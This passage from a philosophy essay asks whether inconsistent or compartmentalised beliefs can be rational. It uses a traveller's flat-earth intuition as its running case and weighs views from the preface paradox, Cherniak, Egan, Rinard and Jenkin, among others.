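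Suppose you receive 100 letters from different reliable people, each reporting the death of someone you love. Your confidence in each letter is 0.95, so you should expect about five to be wrong. It still seems rational to believe each letter and to grieve, since otherwise we could hardly believe anything people told us. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter is mistaken. If you believe this too, your beliefs are inconsistent, but your confidence in each letter can now rise from 0.95 to 0.99. Littlejohn finds it implausible that you could believe all the letters while expecting five mistakes, but had to stop when you learned there was only one.

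This argument seems stronger to me than the preface paradox alone, because anyone who requires consistency must say that good news about the accuracy of your beliefs can make those beliefs irrational.

Martin Smith, who defends a consistency requirement, would point to a different case, in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith thinks a court must not convict all 100, because it would knowingly be convicting an innocent person, even if it doesn't know which one is innocent. Littlejohn agrees that the court shouldn't convict, but thinks the reason is that the evidence is purely statistical. A careful court that tries enough people will almost certainly convict somebody innocent, but that is no reason to stop holding trials. Littlejohn also thinks it matters whether you know which belief is false. If you know only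 that one letter in 100 is wrong, each is still very likely to be right, but if you know which one is wrong, you have to stop believing it.

### Is the author really inconsistent?

Peter Klein goes further than Littlejohn. He thinks having a large inconsistent set of beliefs can even be praiseworthy, because it shows a readiness to reconsider them. In contrast, Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, holds that the preface paradox contains no rational inconsistency.

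Lai asks whether the beliefs of the author, Anna, form a single system. If they are divided into compartments, Lai argues, the consistency requirement doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a single system that guides everything she does. If they form a single system, she has every claim and her reasons for it in view at once, and so has no good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. Lai compares this to a book of only two sentences. If its author vividly remembered both and her reasons for them, it would be absurd for her to add that one was false. Lai concludes that, either way, Anna has no rational beliefs that are inconsistent.

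Neither half of this argument is convincing. Even if the requirement doesn't apply to Anna, her beliefs can still be inconsistent, just as a car can go fast on a road with no speed limit. The natural conclusion would be that she is both rational and inconsistent, which is what Lai wants to deny. The second half overstates the role of memory. An author who forgot nothing, but was only 0.99 sure of each of 500 independent claims, would still have to be 0.993 sure that at least one of them was false. The two-sentence book is absurd because its author's credence that it contains a mistake would be only 0.02.

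Lai considers the reply that Anna might have missed evidence against one of her claims, and answers that this kind of worry leads to scepticism. We would also have to doubt that the furniture is still in the room we just left, since a very skilled thief might have taken it. But a historian who expects one claim in 100 to be wrong bases this on her own record, so an error is hardly a remote possibility. She is also not a sceptic, because she still believes each claim.

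### Minds that cannot check everything

Harman and Cherniak defend inconsistency on the ground that people can't survey all their beliefs at once, but the historian would be inconsistent even if she could.

A person who discovers an inconsistency in her beliefs may see no easy way to remove it, and may lack the time or ability to find the best way. Harman thinks that in some cases she should then live with the inconsistency but limit its effect on the rest of her thinking as much as possible. He recommends this to most people who meet a paradox, such as the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and not true if it is. Someone who can't solve the paradox should keep her ordinary ideas about truth, but she shouldn't use it to prove arbitrary claims, such as that Berlin is in Brazil.

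Harman's reason is that good reasoning has to balance coherence with conservatism, which means changing one's view only for a positive reason and then as little as possible. Inconsistency is an extreme lack of coherence, but it can be rational to leave it alone if removing it would mean giving up too much else. Some inconsistencies also matter too little to be worth resolving. Johnston imagines picking up conflicting beliefs about welding from a lecture and never thinking about welding again. Johnston thinks other inconsistencies need to be resolved by some deadline.

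Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that anyone who has beliefs must remove some of the inconsistencies among them, but need not remove them all. If a person removed none, we could never predict her actions from her beliefs, because she might equally well act on an opposite belief. If having beliefs required removing every inconsistency, no human being would have beliefs. Trying to remove them all would even be irrational, because a person who spent her time checking her beliefs would neglect more urgent needs, including her own survival.

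*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) explains why a memory like ours needs compartments. People can think about only around six items at a time, and the rest of what they know lies inactive in long-term memory. They can't search all of it before every decision, and searching only a part works only if related items are stored together. But people then miss connections between items stored apart. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there, but they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory.

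On this account, people miss some inconsistencies because of the same compartments that help their memory work well overall. Cherniak claims only that people need some compartments, not that their actual ones are the best possible. He also applies a stricter standard to beliefs that a person is considering together. Someone may prove that a = b at one stage of a long proof and that b = c at another, and fail to notice that a = c. If we reminded them of both results and they still couldn't see it, we would wonder whether they had understood us.

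### Two beliefs that exclude each other

The preface defence doesn't apply to someone who believes both that the earth's surface is a plane and that it isn't. Cherniak observes that the defence depends on the number of beliefs. It is reasonable to say that some of one's many beliefs are false, but not to assert only one or two claims and add that one of them is false.

The laws of probability explain why. If two claims p and q exclude each other, the credence that one or other of them is true is the sum of the credences in each:

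credence in p + credence in q = credence in "p or q" ≤ 1

The claims that the earth is flat and that it is round can't both rationally have a credence above one half on the same body of evidence. If belief requires a credence above one half, evidence that makes it rational to believe one makes it irrational to believe the other.

Larger inconsistent sets allow higher credence in each claim. If n claims can't all be true, at most n − 1 of them are. The credences add up to the number of claims one should expect to be true, so their sum can't exceed n − 1. If every claim has the same credence, it can be as high as (n − 1)/n. That is a half for two claims, two thirds for three and 0.99 for 100, which is why the historian can be nearly certain of each claim in her book.

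The traveller has three beliefs that can't all be true, about the shape of the earth, the positions of the cities and her line on the map. In principle, she could have a credence of two thirds in each, but her evidence doesn't support them equally. If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of the first two, as she should, her credence in the third can't be more than 2 − 0.99 − 0.99, or 0.02.

Littlejohn's defence of inconsistent beliefs doesn't help the traveller either. Littlejohn notes that most philosophers require any two beliefs to be consistent, and defends only people who don't know which of their beliefs is false. The traveller knows which of hers is false once someone has stretched a string across the globe.

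One way to resist the proof is to deny that belief requires a credence above one half. Littlejohn describes philosophers who think that believing something can just mean having it as one's best guess. If Venus Williams has a 40 per cent chance of winning a tournament and nobody else has more than 10 per cent, it is natural to say "I think Venus will win". But if the question is whether Venus or someone else will win, the best guess is someone else. These philosophers deny that both guesses are permissible in answer to the same question. Their view still wouldn't make it rational to believe the earth is flat, since that would be nobody's best guess given the traveller's evidence. One could also resist the proof by arguing that each compartment has its own body of evidence.

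The historian has good evidence for each claim in her book, and the difficulty arises only when she considers them together. Someone who believes that the earth is flat, however, is at fault whatever else she believes, because the evidence against it is overwhelming. Her inconsistency is secondary to her failure to respond to that evidence. If she responded properly, she would give up the belief and the inconsistency would disappear.

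### How far limited minds excuse the traveller

Harman's defence fits the traveller better than the preface does, because it doesn't require good evidence for each of the conflicting beliefs. But it is meant for people who can't see how to remove an inconsistency, and she can. She only has to give up the belief that her line is the shortest route, which would change very few of her other beliefs. So conservatism gives her almost no reason to keep that belief.

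Her tendency to reach for the ruler is harder to remove, and Harman's advice about isolation is more useful here. She could rely on the flat picture when she uses a town plan but stop drawing conclusions from it about oceans when she plans a flight. If she followed this advice completely, she would no longer believe that a ruler finds the shortest route between continents, and her beliefs about the route would be consistent. She could then live with a misleading intuition without having to justify a false belief.

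Johnston gives an example that is closer to the flat-earth case than any paradox is. We think of ordinary objects as solid but also as mostly empty space, and we seem to need both ways of thinking, especially in science. It isn't clear that these beliefs conflict, though. A table that is mostly empty space can still hold up a plate, and that may be all we mean in the kitchen when we call it solid. Similarly, calling the ground flat on the way to the station may not conflict with knowing that the earth is round.

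Cherniak's defence works best for a traveller who has never connected the shape of the earth with her map. If she remembers the earth's roundness together with time zones, and the use of rulers together with maps, this usually serves her well, and her mistake is much like the microbiologists'. Her mistake gives us no reason to doubt that she has beliefs.

But Cherniak also has a standard for what people ought to infer. A rational person should draw a conclusion if it follows from her beliefs, if she is capable of drawing it, and if, according to her own beliefs, it would help her get what she wants. Thinking about the earth's curve wouldn't help her walk to the station, so she can ignore it. When she is paying for the aircraft's fuel, she wants the shortest route, and she should conclude that the ruler won't find it, because that conclusion meets all three conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia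 of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that it isn't obvious how many beliefs a person can check for consistency, but three are surely not too many. By Cherniak's standard, she is rational enough to have beliefs but makes a mistake she ought to have avoided.

The defence is weaker for a traveller who knows about her habit. While she looks at the string on the globe, she has both conflicting beliefs in mind and has to meet the stricter standard, which she does by correcting her route. When she picks up the ruler again next month, what she learned from the string is inactive, and Cherniak can explain the relapse as he explained the first mistake. But he also holds that people learn much of how they organise their memories, and that these habits are flexible. After two or three relapses, she has good reason to start associating rulers on wall maps with globes.

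## Can usefulness make it rational to keep the intuition?

The traveller could learn to think of a globe whenever she lays a ruler on a wall map, and still picture the ground as flat when she walks through Berlin, where the flat picture is quick to use and almost never misleads her. Its usefulness there might justify acting as if the earth were flat, believing that it is flat, or having a mind that uses a flat picture for some tasks and a round one for others. Hardly anyone denies that usefulness can justify how a person acts, but whether it can justify what she believes is much more controversial.

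### Running from a predator that probably isn't there

Egan points out that someone can be better off guided by a belief that a predator is nearby, even when her evidence suggests otherwise, because running away needlessly is much less harmful than being eaten. Suppose a woman hears a rustle in the grass, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a predator made it. If she ignores the rustle and a predator is there, she loses 100 units of whatever she values. If she runs away, she loses 1 unit and always escapes.

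| | Loss if there is a predator (10%) | Loss if there isn't (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

She should run, as she should whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 per cent. But she doesn't need to believe there is a predator. Her credence is only 10 per cent, and she can think "It was probably the wind" as she runs. The surveyor who accepts that her site is a plane is in a similar position, since the assumption makes her work easier whether or not she believes it.

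Reacting quickly can reduce the woman's expected loss, but that isn't a reason for her to have the belief as well, because a reflex or an alief could produce the reaction just as quickly. Suppose that weighing up the chances takes so long that a predator, if there is one, catches her half the time. Her expected loss is then nearly 6 units, while a woman who ran at once would lose only 1, whether a belief, a reflex or an alief made her run.

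A belief would help her more than a reflex if she also had to choose a path, remember that one path crosses a river and warn her children, because she would have to combine the danger with other things she knows. But the true belief that there may be a predator would work just as well, unless she couldn't reason with chances quickly enough and had to treat the predator as either present or absent. This may sometimes happen, given Harman's doubts about how far people can reason with probabilities. Even then, the false belief that there is a predator could do harm that a reflex wouldn't, because if she still held it the next day, she might keep her whole village away from its only well.

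Some benefits do depend on belief. Egan mentions that it may be best, all things considered, if an overly optimistic view of one's abilities guides much of what one does. A runner who merely acts as if she could finish a marathon may stop at the first cramp, while a runner who was convinced she could finish would carry on. Johnston discusses Berislav Marušić's example of someone who resolves for the fourth time to give up smoking. The earlier failures are evidence that this attempt will fail too, but the outcome is partly up to the smoker, and expecting to fail could make failure more likely.

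The flat-earth intuition has no benefits of this kind. The ruler line to Los Angeles will still be 1,400 kilometres too long, however confident the traveller is that the earth is flat. As she walks to the station, the true belief that the pavement is roughly level helps her at least as much as the belief that the earth's surface is a plane.

### Keeping mistakes in one place

Perhaps usefulness justifies the division of her mind instead of the belief itself. Egan argues that limited processing power isn't the only excuse for a divided mind, because some minds would do better to be divided even if their power were unlimited. The argument goes roughly like this:

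1. Some of a person's beliefs form automatically, before she has checked them against anything else she believes.
2. The processes that form them, which may include perception, sometimes go wrong.
3. In a fully unified mind, every belief is available for all reasoning and all action.
4. So in a unified mind, a mistaken automatic belief can lead to further false beliefs and misdirect anything the person does.
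5. In a divided mind, the mistake can stay in one compartment, where it affects fewer beliefs and fewer actions.
6. So someone whose beliefs form in this way can be better off with a divided mind.

For example, a driver on a hot road sees what looks like water ahead and automatically believes it is water, though she also believes it hasn't rained for weeks. If her mind were unified, she would have to fit the water into everything else she believes, and she might conclude that a pipe had burst. More processing power would only make her conclude this sooner. If her mind is divided, she can slow down for the water while her other beliefs stay as they were, then use those beliefs to work out that she is looking at a mirage.

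Errors in automatic beliefs could spread to many of the conclusions drawn from them. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of a person's automatic beliefs are true and that mistakes occur independently. If a conclusion depends on ten of these beliefs, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. If she kept new beliefs in a separate compartment until a check had removed four out of five mistakes, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent.

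The claim that processing power makes no difference assumes that a person is stuck with her automatic beliefs for a while, however well she can think. Without that assumption, a unified mind with unlimited processing power could reconsider its belief about the water immediately, so containment would add nothing and Egan's argument would fail.

Mandelbaum (2014) argues that we generally believe what people say even when we know it is false, much as we can get angry at a rock while knowing that a rock is no proper object of anger. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who gave people a fictional police report with some details labelled as false. When another task distracted them, people recommended shorter prison sentences if the false details favoured the accused and longer ones if the false details were incriminating.

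A study by Johnson and Seifert, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, suggests that even a clear correction may not stop people from relying on the information it corrects. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire began, and the sixth withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of the participants still referred to these materials when they answered questions about the fire, for instance by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. More than 90 per cent of them also remembered the correction.

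Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and the correction, though they acknowledge that the theory of automatic belief is controversial. The participants may instead have been guessing, since nobody had told them what else could have caused the fumes. If they did hold both beliefs in separate compartments, the separation did little to contain the mistake, which affected their answers where it could do harm, on why the fire was so intense and why it spread so fast.

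### Does containment recommend a divided mind?

In Egan's argument, keeping beliefs in separate compartments limits the damage from a fault in how people form them. Someone could reply that people should fix the fault instead, by forming beliefs only after checking them, and then they would not need compartments. This is often impractical for human beings, because a driver who waited until she was sure about the water might already have reached it.

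A better alternative would be for perception to produce only an appearance, which becomes a belief after it passes a check. The driver's beliefs could then all belong to one unified system. But this mind would work very much like Egan's divided one. If the appearance makes her brake, look for a way round and warn her passenger, it already does much of what beliefs do. If it does none of these things, it comes too late to be useful. So some containment seems sensible for people who have to act on what they see before they can check it, whatever we call the state they contain.

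Egan doesn't claim that a divided mind is always better than a unified one. Suppose the evidence strongly supports some claim. A divided person who believes the claim in one compartment and has no opinion in the other responds better to the evidence than a unified person who believes the claim is false. In the same way, the traveller is better off than Jack, the conspiracy theorist who consistently believes the earth is flat. But she is worse off than a navigator who believes the earth is round and uses that belief wherever it matters.

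She also divides her beliefs in the wrong place. Egan observes that someone driving around Baltimore does well if she can use her beliefs about Baltimore without recalling everything she knows about New Brunswick, but very badly if she can use only her beliefs about New Brunswick. Suppose the traveller makes 1,000 short trips across Berlin every year and plans one flight to another continent. Relying on the flat picture throughout makes no noticeable difference to the short trips but adds 1,400 kilometres to the flight. If she thinks about the earth's curve every time, she avoids the extra distance but makes 1,000 pointless checks. Harman's advice about isolating an inconsistency leads to the best habit, which is to use the ruler freely on town plans and a globe for oceans. This habit divides her thinking usefully without requiring her to believe anything false.

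Bendaña and Mandelbaum report a finding that might seem to favour a stronger kind of division. Vul and Pashler asked people for figures they were unlikely to know, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when the second question came three weeks later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the errors partly cancelled out because the two guesses drew on different compartments.

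Someone who could use everything she knew at once would presumably have made the better estimate the first time, so this is another benefit for people who can't. It also depends on both guesses being informative. The traveller's two ideas about the route to Los Angeles give lengths of 10,700 and 9,300 kilometres. Averaging them would give 10,000, which is less accurate than the 9,300 she gets from the globe.

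### Beliefs that people seem unable to live without

Containment limits the damage from a belief that isn't worth having. Egan also considers beliefs that are doubtful in theory but indispensable in practice. Suppose a philosophy class convinces a student that nothing causes anything else, that nobody has free will, or that the past is no guide to the future. She can't function with such a view in mind, because she relies on its opposite whenever she decides what to do. Egan suggests that she might rationally keep both beliefs, using the philosophical one when she argues in the seminar room and the ordinary one when she plays billiards afterwards.

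The best-known description of such a life comes from Hume (1978), in *A treatise of human nature*, first published in 1739. By the end of its first book, Hume has found no rational basis for ordinary beliefs about causes, or about objects that go on existing when nobody perceives them. He opens the book's last chapter, *Conclusion of this book*, by comparing himself to a man who has barely escaped shipwreck and still hopes to sail round the globe in the same leaky boat. His questions leave him in a despair that reason can't relieve, though dinner, backgammon and the company of friends can. When he returns to his speculations after three or four hours, they seem "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous".

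Like the traveller, Hume believes different things in different surroundings, and he knows this about himself. But he says that nature restores his everyday beliefs whether or not he can defend them, so his reason for keeping them isn't that they are useful. Later in the chapter he says that we ought to assent to reason where it is lively and mixes with some inclination of ours, and that otherwise it has no claim on us. This rule wouldn't let the traveller dismiss the reasoning that takes her from a globe to the route over Greenland, because that reasoning isn't strained and is just as convincing when she returns to everyday life.

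Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that the belief in free will is indispensable in a stricter sense, because nobody can deliberate about doing something without believing that they can do it. If a woman in a room believes that one of its two doors is locked but doesn't know which, she can wonder which door to try, but she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. If van Inwagen is right, people who deny free will contradict themselves whenever they make a decision. Egan's division would not keep the two beliefs apart, since even in the seminar room a philosopher has to decide what to say next.

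Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, replies that deliberation requires less. A person must not already know what she will do, and she must believe that her deliberating can make a difference. This explains the example of the two doors equally well, because deliberating cannot open a locked door. On Pereboom's account, someone can deny free will and still make decisions without holding inconsistent beliefs. The flat-earth picture is even easier to do without, since navigators cross oceans every day without using it.

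Derek Parfit's case is closer to the traveller's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact that makes some future person you. On this view, if a machine scanned and destroyed your body and built an exact copy on Mars, no deep question would remain about whether the copy was really you. Parfit found the arguments convincing but expected never to quite lose the feeling that there must be a real answer. He compared this to feeling afraid as he looked down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, while knowing that he was in no danger.

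The traveller's flat picture likewise persists beside a belief she never doubts. But Parfit didn't think his old intuition was useful. He found it liberating to believe it was false, and wrote that his own death seemed less bad to him as a result. His fear at the window is also more like the shudder of Gendler's visitors on the glass walkway than like the line the traveller uses to infer where the aircraft will go.

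Jonas Olson comes nearest to recommending that people keep beliefs they consider false because they are useful. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson defends the view that a claim such as "torture is wrong" implies that people have a reason not to torture regardless of what they want, and that the claim isn't true because there are no such reasons. Olson still thinks error theorists may keep their moral beliefs in everyday life, where these beliefs help people cooperate and resist temptation, and attend to the theory when they do philosophy. Ranalli, in *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief*, notes that error theorists apparently do something like this, since they don't suspend judgement about whether it was wrong for someone to mistreat the people they love.

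Another error theorist, Richard Joyce, recommends treating morality as a useful fiction, which is closer to acceptance than to belief. Olson objects that a fiction is a poor defence against temptation, because someone who badly wants to keep a lost wallet can remind himself that the rule against it is only make-believe. This is a good reason to think that belief does something here that acceptance can't. But he could also remind himself of the error theory, and he has a motive to do so just when his moral belief is supposed to help him. The traveller has no comparable reason to believe that the earth is flat, because she has no temptation to resist on the way to the station.

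### When the theory is in dispute

Philosophers disagree about scepticism, free will, personal identity and error theory, but nobody who has looked at the evidence has reason to doubt that the earth is round. This weakens the comparison considerably. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in the error theory still has a credence of 0.4 that some things really are wrong. That may be enough to justify acting as if they are, just as a credence of 0.1 was enough to justify running from the predator. She may also be surer that torture is wrong than she is of any premise in the argument that nothing is wrong, and so have evidence for rejecting that argument. The traveller's credence that the earth is a plane, however, should be practically zero, and her habit of picturing it as one is no reason to doubt that it is round.

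Ranalli defends some everyday beliefs in a different way. Sarah believes that her partner Clara loves her, but loses that belief when she reads a philosophy paper arguing that love doesn't exist and can't find a flaw in the argument. A few days later she reads a reply and gets the belief back. Ranalli thinks Clara could rightly feel wronged by both changes, because neither had anything to do with her. On this view, when a belief is part of a close relationship, a person may disregard theoretical arguments against it. Practical reasons then affect which evidence she considers, but they don't count directly in favour of the belief.

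Ranalli grants that such a person may be epistemically irrational but replies that sometimes we shouldn't care very much about that. This applies only to arguments of the kind found in academic books and lectures, so Sarah wouldn't be entitled to ignore Clara saying "No, I no longer love you". A string stretched across a globe is much more like Clara's remark than like the philosophy paper, since anyone can see what it shows. Giving up the ruler line also wouldn't hurt anybody or change who the traveller is.

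### Is usefulness the wrong kind of reason?

Suppose a billionaire offers the traveller a million euros to believe that the earth is flat. Evidentialists say that the offer gives her a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to take a pill that would produce it, but no reason to believe that the earth is flat. They call the money the wrong kind of reason, because it has nothing to do with the earth's shape. On their view, the flat picture's usefulness in Berlin would also be the wrong kind of reason.

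Thomas Kelly supports evidentialism by pointing out that evidence gives people reasons to believe things regardless of what they want. Someone who hopes to enjoy a film may want to have no beliefs about how it ends. If a friend tells her the ending, she has a reason to believe it, even though believing it would only spoil the film for her. This is good evidence that some reasons to believe don't depend on a person's goals, but it doesn't show that goals can never provide additional reasons.

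Nishi Shah tries to close that gap by describing how we make up our minds. If you ask yourself whether to believe that it is raining, you answer by considering whether it is raining, and you don't consider the advantages of believing it. Shah thinks a reason to believe something must be able to play a part in this deliberation. Since only evidence bears on whether it is raining, only evidence can be a reason to believe that it is.

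The pragmatist Susanna Rinard holds that beliefs should be judged by the same standard as everything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected results, then holding a belief is rational under the same condition. We don't usually say that staying dry is a reason to want to wear a raincoat but no reason to wear one, and Rinard sees no justification for treating belief differently. On her view, the million euros could be a reason of the right kind after all.

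Rinard has a reply to Shah as well. She argues that even if nobody can believe something without evidence, the evidence may only make the belief possible, while the person's reason for having it is practical. Similarly, a woman can't take a train without a ticket, but her reason for taking it may be to see her sister. Clear cases of beliefs that work like this are hard to find. The smoker is perhaps the best candidate, because there is some evidence on each side and believing that this attempt to quit will succeed could help. The traveller with the flat-earth intuition has no equivalent of the ticket, because no evidence supports the claim that the earth is flat. The level look of the ground doesn't support it, since the ground would look the same on a very large ball.

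In *Fragmented Justification*, Pillin (2026) holds that practical goals can matter to justification without being reasons for belief. The same evidence may justify a claim in one compartment of a person's thinking but not in another, and the person's practical goals are among the things that can distinguish the compartments. Pillin also proposes precautionary norms for when and how people may divide their thinking this way. The view could explain why the traveller is justified in calling the ground flat when she wants to reach the station. But if she wants to find the shortest route to Los Angeles, that goal is a reason to use her knowledge of the globe and can't justify leaving that knowledge out.

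The dispute also affects what Egan's containment argument can prove. Egan leaves it open whether the standard for judging divided minds is practical or epistemic. Even if containment counts as an epistemic benefit, because it protects a person's true beliefs from her false ones, that benefit needn't be evidence that a belief is true. In an example from Richard Fumerton, a researcher can win a grant from a religious organisation only by believing in God, and the grant would let her discover many truths. Those discoveries don't make it any more likely that God exists. Likewise, an evidentialist can agree that a person does well to keep her mistakes in a separate compartment and still say that the beliefs in it are irrational.

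Rinard's view gives the traveller little reason to keep the intuition. A pragmatist has to compare a belief with its alternatives, and believing that the ground in Berlin is nearly flat has all the benefits of believing that the whole earth is. Her belief that she can find the shortest route between continents with a ruler has no benefits to make up for the extra 1,400 kilometres. So pragmatists and evidentialists should both tell her to give up that belief if she easily can.

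Rinard and the evidentialist would disagree about someone for whom correcting the mistake is more trouble than it is worth. For example, a retired man in Berlin might have the same false belief about rulers, never plan another flight, and need weeks of practice with a globe to lose the belief. The evidentialist can agree that he has better things to do with those weeks, but will still say that his belief is irrational. If Rinard is right and keeping the belief is his best option, the belief itself is rational, even though it is false and all his evidence is against it.

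## Does it excuse the believer that the intuition cannot be removed?

The retired man in Berlin could lose his false belief about rulers if he gave up a few weeks to it. Other people may be unable to lose the flat-earth intuition whatever they do, and it seems unfair to call someone irrational for failing to do the impossible. The argument runs:

1. Rationality requires only what a person can do.
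2. The traveller can't get rid of her flat-earth intuition.
3. So she breaks no requirement of rationality by keeping it.

"Can't" might mean three things here. No one can make a pencil in a glass of water look straight. A woman who has never learned to read music can't sing from a score today, but she could after some lessons. A man who says he can't learn Finnish may mean only that it isn't worth the years it would take. The argument succeeds only if the traveller's intuition is like the look of the pencil. If training would remove the intuition, she can remove it, though not immediately. If she could remove it but doesn't think it worth the effort, the second premise is false and she needs another defence, such as Rinard's.

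Someone could narrow the first premise so that rationality requires only what a person can do with the skills she already has. But then a gambler who thinks that a run of reds makes black more likely would violate no requirement of rationality until somebody taught him about probability. Helton accepts a limit of this kind but concludes that a state the person can't revise isn't a belief. On that view, there would be no irrational belief to excuse.

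The second premise is true of only part of the flat-earth intuition. The traveller can't stop a field from looking level, but that appearance isn't a mistake. Her belief about the ruler line is a mistake, but she drops it as soon as she sees the string on the globe. Her habit of reaching for the ruler is the best candidate for a mistake she can't get rid of, but nobody has shown that it is permanent. Short lessons haven't removed people's hesitation over other counterintuitive facts, but navigators learn to plan along great circles, and some of Carbon's participants showed no sign of a flat picture. At most, the evidence suggests that she can't lose the habit without practice.

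The first premise is also doubtful. Jack can't simply decide to stop believing in NASA's cover-up, just as someone getting wet can't simply decide to stop believing that it is raining. If "can" meant "can at will", the premise would excuse Jack along with almost everyone else. Richard Feldman, whom Jenkin cites on this point, rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs. He thinks some standards come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and a teacher who can't still falls short. In the same way, believers ought to follow the evidence even if they can't.

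### Reasons that one part of the mind can't use

Jenkin looks for a position between excusing such beliefs completely and treating them like any others. She starts from the requirement that a person's beliefs respond to all the relevant reasons the person has. A belief that fails this requirement is irrational, at least to some degree. A reason is relevant if it bears on whether the belief is true. For example, the fact that France borders Switzerland bears on whether one can drive from Paris to Bern, but not on whether cheddar is a cheese. A person has a reason if she can use it to guide her inferences or actions somewhere in her thinking, even if she can't use it everywhere. The traveller uses the roundness of the earth to set her watch, so she still has that reason when she draws her line with a ruler.

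The requirement that beliefs respond to reasons has exceptions. A belief needn't respond to a reason too long for any human mind to grasp, or to one that a person misses because something more important has all her attention. These exceptions come from limits on memory and attention, which are basic features of the mind. Encapsulation is also a basic feature of the mind, so perhaps it creates an exception too.

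Jenkin uses "Lenience" for the view that a believer is excused if she can't remove the intuition. In its favour, nobody chooses how her mind is divided, and it isn't obvious how she could respond to a reason that the relevant part of her mind can't reach. Some philosophers also doubt that a belief is a person's own if it ignores her reasons. The opposite view, "Austerity", is that a belief is just as irrational when encapsulation keeps it from responding to a reason as when laziness or pride does. Its supporters can point out that the structure of a person's mind is part of who she is, not an outside force, such as a threat, that removes her control.

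Lewis's beliefs about Princeton count against Lenience. He had everything he needed to work out which way Nassau Street ran, and most people would call his beliefs irrational even though they were compartmentalized. Jenkin argues that inconsistency wasn't the only thing wrong with them. If Lewis had decided on a whim that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest, his beliefs would have been consistent and true, but he would still have ignored his reasons.

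A second case against Lenience comes from chess. After years of practice, masters see at a glance which moves are available, including castling, in which the king and a rook move together. Jenkin imagines an amateur who can explain the rules and has played long enough to acquire this skill, but hasn't. She scans a board on which she could castle, sees no such move and automatically believes there isn't one. Her belief seems irrational in a way that a complete beginner's wouldn't, because the beginner doesn't know the rules.

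A pencil that looks bent in water counts against Austerity. Jenkin thinks that each time you glance at it you briefly believe that it is bent, even if you understand refraction, and this fleeting belief hardly seems irrational. Jenkin also compares two employees who have both had raises and good reviews. The first believes that she is doing well but can't shake off her anxiety. The second feels relaxed but keeps believing that she is about to lose her job. Both seem somewhat irrational, but the second seems more so. Both have beliefs that clash with their feelings, so a requirement that beliefs and feelings fit together wouldn't explain the difference. Jenkin explains it by arguing that emotions are more encapsulated than beliefs.

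These verdicts lead to Jenkin's own view, "Architectural Sensitivity". On this view, a belief that fails to respond to a reason because of encapsulation is irrational, but the more encapsulated the system that produced it, the less irrational it is.

| Belief or feeling | Encapsulation | Irrationality |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street | Weak | High |
| The first employee's anxiety | Moderate | Moderate |
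| The amateur's belief that she can't castle | Moderate, given years to learn | Moderate |
| The belief that the pencil is bent | Strong | Very slight |
| A belief from a perfectly encapsulated system, if there are any | Complete | None |

Jenkin calls the relation inverse proportion, which can't be exact. If doubling the encapsulation halved the irrationality, the irrationality would never reach zero.

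The comparison of the employees is the weakest evidence for this scale because it sets a feeling beside a belief. We may judge the second employee more harshly just because a belief is supposed to be true and a feeling of anxiety isn't, at least not in the same way. The contrast between Lewis and the pencil is better evidence, provided that glancing at the pencil really produces a belief. Jenkin acknowledges that the whole argument depends on intuitions about cases, which might be wrong about what rationality requires.

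The scale also has the awkward consequence that avoiding evidence against a belief can make the belief less irrational. Suppose another woman avoids globes for twenty years, until seeing a string stretched across one barely affects what she believes when she looks at a wall map. Her knowledge of the globe is now harder to use at the map, so her belief in the ruler line has become less irrational. Jenkin could reply that we should assess the woman separately from her belief. Jenkin allows that a person's rationality may depend partly on how well she looks after the processes that give her reasons, and this woman has looked after hers badly.

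### Where the traveller belongs on the scale

According to Jenkin, how encapsulated a system is depends on what information it can use, how often and how quickly it can use it, in how many situations, with how much effort, and from which parts of the mind. Some of these factors suggest that the traveller's thinking at the wall map is hardly encapsulated. Once she sees the string, she corrects her route immediately and with little effort. Others suggest more encapsulation. She seldom thinks of the globe at a wall map unless something prompts her, and she relapses the next month, whereas Lewis did not. Jenkin adds the factors together but doesn't explain how to weigh a quick correction against a relapse.

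Even so, the traveller's case is much closer to Lewis's than to the pencil's. Labelling the pencil as straight would not stop it from looking bent, but a note on the map reading "Check the globe" would probably stop her from believing that the ruler line is the shortest route. Her belief is therefore rather more than moderately irrational by Jenkin's standard, with a small allowance for how rarely she thinks of the globe. The scale doesn't apply to laziness, so she gets no allowance if she reads the note and doesn't bother to fetch the globe.

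Jenkin's view may seem to conflict with "ought implies can", because it counts some beliefs as irrational even though the person can't change them on the spot. Jenkin replies that encapsulated systems can very often respond to reasons over time. Years of play change what a chess master sees, and therapy can change how an anxious employee feels. Jenkin also distinguishes encapsulation from lack of control. We can control what we see by closing our eyes, and can interrupt anxiety by watching cat videos, but neither makes vision or emotion more responsive to reasons. Conversely, stereotypes can influence ordinary reasoning, which isn't encapsulated, even when a person tries to prevent it.

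The tendency to favour one's own group is involuntary and seems to be inborn, but few people would conclude that the prejudices it produces are rational. If those prejudices are irrational, being hard to remove doesn't make a belief rational. But this example supports Austerity about as well as it supports Jenkin, since it doesn't show that a prejudice is any less irrational for being hard to remove.

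### Judging a belief false and still having it

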